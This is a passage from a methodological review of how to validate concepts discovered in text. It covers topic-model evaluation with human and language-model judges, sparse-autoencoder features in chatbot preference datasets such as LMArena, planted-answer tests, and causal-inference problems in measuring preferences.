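| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LDA | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| Contextualized Topic Model | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| BERTopic | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Reference clusters | 0.80 | 0.86 | – | – |

People can evidently do the task consistently when the category is clear. Agreement varied a lot between topics from the same model, and Hoyle and colleagues warn against using these averages to rank the models.

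The test can reveal disagreements about a topic's scope that a check of the word list would miss. One BERTopic topic from the bills had words including student, school, education and schools, which are about as coherent as a list can be. The judges all saw that the topic was about education, but they disagreed about its scope. One named it "K-12 federal education legislation", which covers schooling up to the age of about 18, and another named it "Educational reform and students' welfare". Their scores for a bill about community colleges averaged 2.5 with a standard deviation of 1.7, and their agreement on the topic as a whole was slightly below chance.

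People generally agreed with one another more than with the models. On Wikipedia, LDA's topic shares matched people's judgments best and BERTopic's matched worst, and several BERTopic topics correlated negatively with those judgments. BERTopic did better when the test was only whether a document belonged to a topic, as expected of a clustering method.

### Language models in place of the judges

Hoyle and colleagues also gave the task to six language models. To compare each with the human judges, they left out one person at a time and checked whether the language model's answers or that person's were closer to those of the remaining people. For GPT-4o mini, the probability of doing at least as well as a randomly chosen person on a document was 0.56 for ratings and 0.68 for rankings on Wikipedia, and 0.65 and 0.71 on the bills. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model than most of the others, scored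 only 0.22 and 0.36 on Wikipedia. Hoyle and colleagues conclude that the best language models are statistically indistinguishable from a human annotator.

This is good evidence that a language model can replace *one* crowdworker, which is a lower standard than it may seem. The statistical test gives the language model an allowance of 0.1. Its answer is also averaged over five attempts, while each person answers once. The language models generally did better on the bills, where people agreed less, because one person's noisy answers are easy to beat.

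Replacing a whole panel is harder. Disagreement between people is one of the best signs of a bad topic, as with the education bills, and a single simulated judge can't show it. Hoyle and colleagues list this as the main limitation of their method. Asking one language model the same question five times probably wouldn't solve this, because its answers may vary much less than five people's.

The results for whole topics are weaker too. Hoyle and colleagues ranked the topics by how well the topic shares matched people's judgments, then ranked them again using a language model's judgments. For GPT-4o mini, the two rankings correlated at 0.22 to 0.31, depending on the task and collection. Rankings based on a single person's judgments did about as well, at 0.09 to 0.41, while rankings by NPMI, the usual coherence score, correlated at −0.18 to 0.01. A language model is therefore a much better guide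 than NPMI, but neither it nor a single person can reliably pick out the good topics.

The judges were crowdworkers with degrees, so a language model that matches them might not match a specialist looking for something in particular. All the texts were in English. Hoyle and colleagues also adjusted their prompts on Wikipedia topics, so performance on an unfamiliar collection could be lower. But the language models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may well do better.

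The procedure would suit WIMHF's features, with pairs of responses in place of documents. Judges would read seven pairs with a range of activations, describe the difference, and then decide which response in each of seven new pairs has more of it. The new pairs should include some on which the feature is inactive. If each response is 150 words long, a judge would read 4,200 words per feature, which takes about 17 minutes. With four judges for each of 32 features, the reading would take about 36 hours in total.

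### The human checks in WIMHF

Movva and colleagues compared their features with the reasons some Community Alignment annotators had written for preferring a response. WIMHF never used these explanations. For 5,000 pairs, GPT-5 read the annotator's explanation and the descriptions of the four active features, and judged whether any of them concerned the same thing. For example, one annotator wrote that a list made a bike route easier to read, which matched a feature about lists. At least one active feature matched in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features.

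The gap is far too large to be due to chance. If the four features match independently, the figures imply that an active feature matches an explanation about 21% of the time and an inactive one about 10%. A rate near 100% is unrealistic because annotators' explanations are often short or vague, and people don't know their own reasons very well.

But the comparison with inactive features is somewhat too easy to pass, because common features are more likely to be active and some of them would match almost any explanation. "Directly answers prompts with concrete, practical suggestions" is active on 24% of pairs, but it would be among four random inactive features on only about 11%. Many annotators praise a response for being helpful or practical, so this feature would raise the active group's score even if its activations were random. A better control would compare each explanation with the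 features active on some *other* pair. Common features would then appear equally often in both groups, and only a real connection between the explanation and its own pair could produce a gap.

GPT-5 was also instructed to ignore direction, so the feature "does not discuss AI" counts as a match even if the annotator liked the discussion of AI. This is sensible for finding out whether a feature concerns something people notice, but the 60.4% is therefore no evidence that WIMHF gets the direction of a preference right. The explanations could also be used to test direction, by checking whether the annotator praised or criticised the quality that the chosen response had more of.

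In the other check, three machine-learning researchers from outside the project rated 47 descriptions from five datasets. The median rating was "interpretable" for all 47 and "helpful" for 41. "Helpful" meant that the rater would explore the concept further when studying what people prefer. Movva and colleagues call this a basic "sniff test", which seems right.

Movva and colleagues chose the 47 from features that had passed the fidelity check. They took the ten with the largest effects in each dataset and kept those that still predicted votes when all ten were in the same regression. This was reasonable, since rating everything would have taken far longer and these are the features a reader would look at first. But the 47 were not a random sample, so the result doesn't apply to the other features on the lists, such as "offers options and meta-analysis instead of a single polished output",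 which has no measurable effect on LMArena votes and is harder to picture.

The raters also saw no decoys. A judge who finds everything meaningful would fail an intrusion test but produce a perfect score here. GPT-5 writes clear phrases whatever examples it gets, so its description of a meaningless feature might well have seemed interpretable too. Good decoys would include descriptions that failed the fidelity check and descriptions of randomly generated features. Real descriptions from the wrong dataset would work well for the helpfulness rating. If raters found a Reddit feature as helpful for understanding HH-RLHF as HH-RLHF's own features, their ratings would reflect how interesting the phrase sounds.

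### Planted answers

Jiang and colleagues tested their reader-model SAE on pairs of datasets whose main difference they knew, so they could check what it found against the right answer. In one set of tests, GPT-4o had rewritten 500 chatbot responses in 13 different tones. The other set compared film descriptions from one genre with those from all the others. They took the five features whose frequency differed most between the two datasets and had GPT-5 score how closely the features' descriptions matched the known difference, giving 1 for the same meaning, 0.5 for a related one and 0 for neither.

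The SAE averaged 0.80 for tones and 0.75 for genres. GPT-5, which read the two datasets and described their main difference in a sentence, scored 0.78 and 0.90. The SAE did about as well as GPT-5 on tone and worse on genre, even though the scoring prompt gives credit for the closest match among several candidates.

The partial matches would be harder to use than their scores suggest. For the "organized" tone, one of the leading features was "Q/A transition points in educational content", which counts as related. A reader who knows the answer can see the connection, but is unlikely to infer "organized" from that phrase alone.

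Their other test was closer to a search for something unexpected. They added ten texts written by a language model to 990 from the Pile, a large, varied collection of text. The added texts were in Croatian and full of emojis in one version, discussed the rules of baseball in slang in another, and gave conservative opinions on economics in an academic tone in a third. The task was to find the unusual combination. The method computed the NPMI of pairs of features, as a coherence score does for pairs of words, and kept pairs that often occurred together but had descriptions with different meanings. Requiring different meanings removes obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet".

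The SAE recovered the planted combinations. A language model that read the same 1,000 texts and listed up to ten correlations found them only some of the time, and merely shuffling the texts could change the result. In a larger version with 10,000 texts, it read ten batches of 1,000. The table shows how many of the ten batches led it to each combination:

| Planted combination | 0.2% of texts | 0.5% of texts | 1% of texts |
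| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Croatian and emojis | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Baseball and slang | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Economics and academic tone | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Economics and conservative views | 1 | 3 | 6 |

This is an advantage for the SAE when the combination is rare. But at 0.5% or more, someone who read all the language model's suggestions, at most 100, would have seen every combination at least once. The SAE also produces a list of candidates, and Jiang and colleagues identified the right ones by searching the descriptions for words such as "Croatian" and "emoji". A user who didn't know what to search for would have to read the list. A fairer comparison would count how many entries a person has to read with each method to find the planted combination.

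The planted qualities were also rare in the other texts, which made their combination easier to detect. Suppose the Croatian feature is active only on the ten planted texts out of 1,000. If the emoji feature is active on those ten texts and ten others, the NPMI of the pair is log 50/log 100 = 0.85, above the cut-off of 0.8 in the larger version. If it is active on the ten planted texts and 90 others, the NPMI is 0.5 and the method misses the pair.

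These results don't carry over to a small SAE trained on embeddings. The reader-model SAE already had features for Slavic languages and emojis before it was applied to the collection, whereas WIMHF learns its 32 features from the dataset. A quality found in 1% of pairs may not get a feature. A researcher could easily test this by adding a proverb to one response in 5% of pairs, retraining the SAE, and looking for a feature whose activations pick out the altered responses. Repeating the test at 1%, 2% and 10%, and with other qualities, would show how common a difference must be before WIMHF finds it.

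### Known categories and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues recommend SAEs mainly for finding concepts nobody had thought of, so agreement with existing categories may seem irrelevant. Measuring it can even penalize a good method. Suppose a topic model finds a corruption topic in newspaper articles that editors have labelled as sport, politics or health. The topic includes articles with all three labels, so its purity is low, yet it may be the most interesting one in the collection.

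This is a good reason not to choose a method by its ARI alone. It is a weaker objection to planted answers, because the method isn't given the answer the researcher planted. If WIMHF missed a proverb planted in 5% of pairs, it would be hard to trust it to find an unexpected quality that was equally common and no more prominent. Finding a planted answer is less informative than missing one, since researchers tend to plant things that are easy to name, and an unfamiliar concept may not be easy to name.

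Agreement between people doesn't require a known category either. The judges in *ProxAnn* had no list of correct names. If four people describe a surprising feature in similar terms and apply it to new pairs in the same way, their agreement is good evidence that the feature is a usable concept, even if no codeset has ever contained it.

Evidence from outside the method can also confirm an unexpected finding. In 10,000 examples from Tulu-3's training data, Jiang and colleagues noticed that features for mathematics and lists in the prompt tended to occur with a feature for "hope" in the response. The cause was a stock phrase, "I hope it is correct", at the end of mathematical answers. Using new prompts, they found that Tulu-3 had learned the phrase and sometimes used it even in answers about coding, while a related model never used it. The Tulu-3 paper confirmed that the phrase came from a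 formatting instruction given to the model that wrote the data.

The preference against refusals that WIMHF found on LMArena has some support of this kind. Movva and colleagues note that Zhiyuan Zeng and colleagues, who used language models and clustering instead of an SAE, also found many LMArena votes at odds with safety. A third method, Inverse Constitutional AI, in which a language model proposes principles from individual pairs, did not find the preference. Its ten leading principles for each dataset were mostly broader, so the absence of a specific pattern from them is only weak evidence against that pattern.

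## Using discovered concepts to make claims about a dataset

When two methods find the same pattern in LMArena's votes, the pattern is probably real. But the claim that "users dislike refusals" also assumes that an activation represents the concept of refusal and that its correlation with votes reflects a preference.

### From a feature to a preference

WIMHF's win-rate figures come from a simplified version of its regression on the votes. For each feature, Movva and colleagues drop the pairs where the activation is zero. They replace the other activations with 1 if response A has more of the feature and 0 if response B does, and refit the regression with the length difference as a control. The reported effect is the average, over these pairs, of

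$$\sigma(\alpha+\beta_j+\gamma\,\ell_\Delta)-\sigma(\alpha+\gamma\,\ell_\Delta)$$

This is the predicted chance that A wins when A has more of the feature, minus that same chance when B has more, with the length difference unchanged.

An effect of −31 points for refusals means that a response that refuses wins about a third of the time against one that doesn't. The effect is the difference between two chances of winning, which add up to about 100% because WIMHF assigns the letters at random, so they must be about 34.5% and 65.5%. It is easy to misread the effect as a fall from 50% to 19%. Strong and weak activations count equally in this figure.

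Movva and colleagues say they can't be sure that any feature causes people's choices, but that a model can learn a preference from the data even if it isn't causal. A correlation may therefore be enough for a developer who wants to predict what a reward model will learn. A claim about what people want also needs evidence that the feature causes their choices.

The average can also hide disagreement among annotators. On Community Alignment, "uses narrative prose, not lists" has the largest effect, −48 points, meaning annotators choose prose only about 26% of the time. Yet Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of the annotators prefer paragraphs to lists.

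### What raters reward in different datasets

WIMHF's strongest finding on LMArena is that voters dislike refusals. "Cautious, noncommittal framing" has an effect of −21 points, and avoiding sexual roleplay or descriptions has an effect of −14. In the pairs where the refusal feature is strongest, voters almost always chose the response that complied, even when it was sexual or harmful. These voters had usually written the requests themselves, and someone who asks for an explicit story will probably vote for the chatbot that writes it. The votes are therefore poor evidence of what the wider public thinks chatbots should refuse.

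The raters of PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF had nearly the opposite preference, since they disliked responses that went along with harmful requests.

These comparisons are loose because each dataset has its own SAE and features. GPT-5-mini labeled the same dozen concepts in every dataset, which allows a fairer comparison, and some preferences reverse between datasets. Flippant jokes raise the predicted win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lower it on HH-RLHF. LMArena's voters strongly prefer an informal tone, while the largest effect on PRISM is a preference against it. A critical stance that stresses harms is favored on Reddit and disfavored on Community Alignment. Developers often train on a mixture of such datasets, and the standard training method doesn't explicitly model disagreement, so opposite preferences may cancel out or combine unpredictably.

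A correct estimate can still suggest the wrong explanation. On Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability has an effect of −34 points. A simple explanation is that sustainability is irrelevant to questions like the one about formal outfits. The more obvious explanation, that the annotators don't care about the environment, is unlikely to be the main reason, because 75% of them describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model could still learn to penalise the subject everywhere, even in answers to questions about it.

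Irrelevance may not be the whole explanation, because the effect varies significantly with the annotators' politics and country. Across annotators, the sustainability coefficient has a mean of −0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.22. If the coefficients are normally distributed, as the regression assumes, about 10% of annotators favour such responses.

### Reversing 1,000 votes

When Movva and colleagues reversed the votes on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, a reward model's accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. An accuracy of 8.9% is far below chance, so training on the original votes had led the model to score unsafe answers above safe ones. Accuracy on the rest of the benchmark, including mathematics and instruction following, did not change by more than the margin of error.

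The same edit changed LMArena's ranking of chatbots. When Movva and colleagues recomputed the Elo ratings, which are based on wins and losses, the ratings of 16 of 30 chatbots changed by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

This is strong evidence that the votes with the feature's highest values teach a reward model unsafe preferences. It is much weaker evidence for GPT-5's description of the feature, because Movva and colleagues chose which votes to reverse by the feature's activation. If GPT-5 had described the feature as "mentions the weather", they would have reversed the same 1,000 votes and the accuracy would have risen just as much.

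The experiment doesn't show whether the feature concerns refusals of harmful requests or refusals in general. Reversing votes against any kind of refusal might train a reward model to score refusals higher, which would help it on questions where refusing is correct. The evidence that the strongest pairs involve toxic requests comes from reading them. Testing the new reward model separately on harmless requests that sound dangerous would show whether it can distinguish them from harmful ones.

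Movva and colleagues also don't compare the feature with simpler ways of choosing the pairs, such as searching for phrases like "I can't assist with that" or asking a language model to find refusals of harmful requests. These might have worked just as well, so the result shows that the feature was good enough for choosing the pairs, but not that an SAE was necessary.

### Effects of partly accurate descriptions

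When a description covers only some of the pairs on which a feature is active, the feature's effect is an average over the described concept and everything else. In a sample of 10,000 LMArena pairs, for example, the refusal feature would be active on 1,600, but only 880 would contain an explicit refusal. Suppose all 880 are among the active pairs, which leaves 720 of some other kind. The overall effect of −31 points is then compatible with very different effects of an actual refusal:

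| Effect on the 720 other pairs | Effect of an explicit refusal |
| --- | --- |
| −10 points | −48 points |
| −31 points | −31 points |
| −50 points | −15 points |

In the last row, voters object mainly to something in the other pairs, perhaps lectures or excessive caution. A developer who made the chatbot refuse less often would be fixing the smaller problem.

The solution is to have a judge label a random sample of pairs for the described concept, then use those labels in the regression instead of the activations. The comparison between datasets used GPT-5-mini as the judge, so its results are about the concepts as GPT-5-mini labeled them.

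Labels contain errors too, but the effect of these errors is easier to predict. If the judge picks the wrong response in a share $e$ of pairs, regardless of which response won, the measured effect is the true effect multiplied by $1-2e$. With 10% errors, a true effect of −30 points is measured as −24. Different error rates can make a preference look stronger in one dataset than in another, but they can't reverse it unless the judge is wrong more than half the time. The reversals between datasets are therefore safer findings than the differences in size, though they would be less safe if the judge tended to credit the better response with whatever quality it was asked about.

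*How to make causal inferences using texts* (Egami, Fong and colleagues, 2022) similarly recommends asking whether an effect has the same direction in two countries instead of comparing its size, but for a different reason. A measure of right-wing populism in American editorials might be based on support for tariffs, while a British one would depend more on hostility to the European Union, so a score of 0.9 doesn't mean the same thing on both.

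### Discovering and testing on the same texts

A researcher who searches many features for large effects will find some by chance. Suppose raters ignore all 32 features, and each feature is active on 1,000 pairs. Each estimated effect then has a standard error of about 3 points, and the largest of the 32 will typically be around 7 points, positive or negative. Estimates of that feature's effect on new pairs would average zero.

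This is a minor concern for the main WIMHF findings, because the SAE learns its features without seeing the votes, and an effect of −31 points estimated from thousands of pairs can't plausibly be luck. Small effects of rare features deserve more suspicion, and so do features chosen because they predict the outcome, as in HypotheSAEs. The risk is also higher if a researcher tries several SAEs and publishes the list with the most striking effects.

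Egami and colleagues point out a deeper problem that arises when the categories depend on who is treated. They imagine four people who answer an open question after either a treatment or a control message. Two would write about candidates' morals if treated and taxes if not, and the other two about polarization if treated and immigration if not. Treating only the first two produces answers about morals and immigration, while treating only the other two produces answers about taxes and polarization. A researcher who derives the categories from the answers would get a different set in each case, so the experiment has no fixed quantity to estimate.

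Their solution is to split the texts.

1. Divide the texts at random into a training set and a test set before doing anything else, including preprocessing. Half and half is the default.
2. Discover the categories in the training set, trying as many models as necessary.
3. Read the training texts, check that the labels fit, and write down the final labels with example documents.
4. Apply the fixed categories to the test set once and estimate the effects.
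5. Check whether the labels also fit the test texts, without changing anything.

Splitting the data makes estimates less precise. In the example with 1,000 active pairs, keeping half for testing raises the standard error from about 3 points to 4.5. The loss is smaller with more data, and the split needn't be even. For a large collection of complaints to a US consumer agency, Egami and colleagues used 10% for discovery and 90% for testing.

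The last step can also require collecting new data. In a survey experiment, Egami and colleagues asked people how the government should treat a man convicted of entering the country illegally. Some respondents read that he had already been to prison, once for a violent crime, and others read that he never had. The researchers fitted a topic model to half the answers and kept the other half as a test set. They labelled the topics using three categories they had chosen beforehand: prison, deportation and permission to stay. When they opened the test set, they found that some of these labels were wrong. Correcting them then would have defeated the purpose of the split, so they ran the experiment again with 1,094 new respondents. This time two of the researchers labelled the topics independently and agreed on the labels before opening the test set. Respondents who read about the criminal record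 wrote more about maximum punishment and deportation.

A language model can also overfit when it reads two groups of texts and suggests how they differ. Modarressi, Spiess and Venugopal (2025), in *Causal Inference on Outcomes Learned from Text*, therefore split the sample. They call for people to label the texts before making a substantive claim about a difference.

With only a few hundred texts, splitting the dataset may leave too few for either purpose. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) avoids the split by using an SAE already trained on other text. The SAE's roughly 10,000 features are fixed in advance, so the researcher can test all of them at once on the whole dataset. The procedure limits the probability of $k$ or more false discoveries, where the researcher chooses $k$. Allowing a few false discoveries makes it easier to detect real ones.

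In Carlson's method, a language model describes only the features that pass, and a classification task on held-out texts measures the quality of each description. Because the descriptions are written afterward, the error guarantee applies only to the numbered features, and a real difference can still get a misleading description.

### Correlated traits

Neither splitting the data nor testing many features at once removes confounding. Egami and colleagues discuss experiments in which people rate a political candidate after reading the candidate's biography. Assigning biographies at random doesn't assign the traits within them at random. If biographies that mention military service also tend to mention a stable family life, an apparent effect of service may be due to family life instead. To interpret the comparison causally, the researcher has to assume either that the unmeasured traits are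 unrelated to the measured one or that they don't affect the ratings.

Paired responses remove part of this problem because both answer the same question, so its subject can't favour either one. The responses still differ in many ways at once. LMArena's responses also come from different chatbots, and WIMHF's standard regression doesn't control for which chatbot wrote each response. Suppose stronger chatbots win 60% of the time because they are more accurate, and they wrote the Markdown response in 80% of the pairs that differ in formatting. Even if nobody cared about Markdown, the Markdown response would win 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56% of the time, against 44% for the other response. That is an apparent effect of 12 points, compared with the 19 that WIMHF reports.

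Movva and colleagues checked whether responses without sexual content might lose only because many of them are refusals. The effect persisted when they controlled for the refusal feature, and it didn't change when they removed every pair with an explicit refusal. These results rule out explicit refusals as the sole explanation, but they don't rule out other traits that accompany sexual content.

Xu and colleagues offer two ways to take such a variable into account while choosing features. The simpler one compares each text with others from the same group. Consider 2,000 invented speeches in Congress, half by members from western states:

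| Region | Speeches by party X | Speeches by party Y | Share that mention national parks, both parties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| West | 700 | 300 | 20% |
| Elsewhere | 400 | 600 | 2% |

Overall, party X mentions parks in 148 of 1,100 speeches (13.5%) and party Y in 72 of 900 (8%), so parks look like a partisan subject. Subtracting each region's average from both the feature and the party variable removes the difference. Xu and colleagues also give more weight to texts from small groups, so that large groups don't determine which features are selected.

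They tested this method on summaries of bills in which they had planted differences for it to find. When the relevant topics were rare in one of the two groups, an ordinary Lasso scored 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how closely its hypotheses matched the planted differences. Subtracting averages and reweighting raised the score to 0.73.

That method assumes that a difference has the same direction in every group. If the direction can reverse, Xu and colleagues add the product of each feature and the grouping variable to the regression, which allows the effect to vary. Only this method recovered planted differences that reversed between two periods. In the other test it did slightly worse than the ordinary Lasso (0.36), so researchers need some idea of whether the differences in their data reverse.

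For WIMHF, reversal is the more relevant possibility. Each letter wins about half the time for every kind of question, so subtracting group averages would change little. But suppose the environment is relevant to 10% of the questions on which the sustainability feature is active. If responses that emphasise sustainability win 60% of the time on those questions and 30% on the rest, they win 33% overall, which matches the reported effect of −34 points. Annotators would then *like* such responses when the environment is relevant. A judge could sort the questions by relevance, and a regression with a product term would test whether the effect reverses.

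### Using features only to propose categories

The r/ChatGPT study separates discovery from measurement. After setting aside the features they didn't need, Dai and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini judge whether each post fit each remaining description, taking the majority of three answers as the label. They calculated all their trends from these labels, so the results weren't affected when the SAE activated on a post that didn't fit the description or failed to activate on one that did.

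To relate the trends to product releases, they modelled the share of posts with each label as a line that can bend on twelve dates:

$$\lambda(t)=\beta_0+\sum_{j=1}^{12}\gamma_j\max(0,\,t-\tau_j)$$

Here $\tau_j$ is the date of a major release and $\gamma_j$ is the change in slope on that date. They refitted the line to 100 random resamples of the posts and kept a change in slope if it appeared in at least half of the resamples.

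Posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy and posts about feeling attached to it both began to rise after GPT-4o was released on 13 May 2024. The two groups overlap little, with 2,253 and 2,926 posts respectively and 364 in both. Meanwhile, posts about basic use and about applications such as programming declined, which Dai and colleagues interpret as a sign that ChatGPT had become an ordinary product. They built a monitoring method that updates as posts arrive, and found that it could have detected the growth in emotional use by October 2024.

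The analysis doesn't make a formal causal claim about GPT-4o. The trend line can change slope only on release dates, so a change with another cause in the same months would also appear to begin at a release. The trends also measure what people choose to post about, which can differ greatly from what they do. In company data, only about 2% of ChatGPT messages involved companionship or social or emotional issues. Yet in the week after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, at least 30% of the complaints about the change involved emotional use.

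Labelling errors would affect the size of a category more than its trend. If the judge wrongly applied the therapy label to 0.5% of the other posts, about 675 of the 2,253 therapy posts would be mistakes. A constant error rate would add roughly the same share every month, so it couldn't produce the rise. But the rise could come from an error rate that changed with the way people write about ChatGPT, so having people check samples of posts from before and after May 2024 would be useful.

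This design follows Peng and colleagues' advice to use SAEs to discover unknown concepts. A familiar concept can still be "unknown" in their sense. For example, a researcher who understands surprise may not know that it predicts clicks on headlines.

Peng and colleagues cite two large evaluations in which SAEs performed poorly on concepts named in advance: the study by Kantamneni and colleagues and one by Wu and colleagues (2025). Wu and colleagues tested detection of 500 concepts and found that prompting a language model worked better than using an SAE feature. Prompting and fine-tuning also worked better for making a model's output contain a chosen concept. Peng and colleagues suggest that SAEs may do worse at detection because an SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original representation.

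The argument supports a division of labour between features and other methods, but it doesn't rule out using features for known concepts. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that results for known concepts are improving, especially when cost matters. The reversed votes are also a partial counterexample, because Movva and colleagues successfully acted directly on a feature. Still, once someone has read the pairs and written "refuses a toxic request", the concept is known, and a language model can look for it in every pair. Reversing 1,000 votes chosen by the language model, then comparing the resulting reward model with the one from Movva and colleagues, would show whether the activations contain anything useful that the phrase leaves out.

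### Topics as measures in political science

When a judge applies the phrase, the claim depends on whether the phrase and the judge capture the intended concept. Political scientists faced this question when they began using topic shares as variables, for example to compare how much different senators talk about an issue. In *Text as Data*, Grimmer and Stewart (2013) advised researchers to "validate, validate, validate" and warned that automated methods are no substitute for careful thought.

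*Topics, Concepts, and Measurement* (Ying, Montgomery and Stewart, 2021) describes how early users of topic models validated their topics. They read many documents from each topic, then checked whether it became more or less common in response to outside events and whether it agreed with other measures of the same thing. For instance, Grimmer showed in an analysis of press releases that senators talked more about the issues handled by committees they chaired. Such checks are persuasive because the researcher can predict the answer without the topic model, but researchers have to design each one for a particular study.

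As topic models became routine, researchers reported fewer of these checks. Ying and colleagues reviewed 20 articles that mentioned topic models and appeared in three leading political science journals between 2018 and early 2021. Nineteen showed lists of words, and over half showed nothing else. Only five reported a check designed for the study's own topics.

Word lists can leave important ambiguities about what a topic covers. In a model of senators' Facebook posts, the top words of one topic included health, care, access, affordable and medicaid. After reading 50 of its posts, Ying and colleagues labelled the topic "Healthcare/Reproductive Rights". Finding that women in Congress talk more about healthcare would be quite different from finding that they talk more about reproductive rights.

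To test labels like this one, Ying and colleagues adapted topic intrusion, showing workers the researchers' labels instead of word lists. When all the labels concerned domestic policy, workers found the intruding label 70.3% of the time if the labels were written after reading documents and 49.0% if they were written from word lists alone, compared with 25% for guessing. When the intruder concerned foreign or military affairs, workers found it over 90% of the time with either set of labels. Even the better labels would therefore be risky for a claim that depends on distinguishing two closely related topics.

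Likewise, with WIMHF, fairly rough descriptions could support a claim that only needs to distinguish refusals from formatting, but a claim about different kinds of refusal would need much better descriptions.

Both newer studies contain results that can serve as the older kind of check. WIMHF recovers preferences for relevant answers and structured formatting, which earlier research had already found by other means. In the r/ChatGPT data, three of the four features that rose most in the week after GPT-5's release were complaints about the change. Because these results are unsurprising, they help show that the measures work. But each result supports only the features it involves, so a claim about sustainability or emotional attachment needs a separate check.
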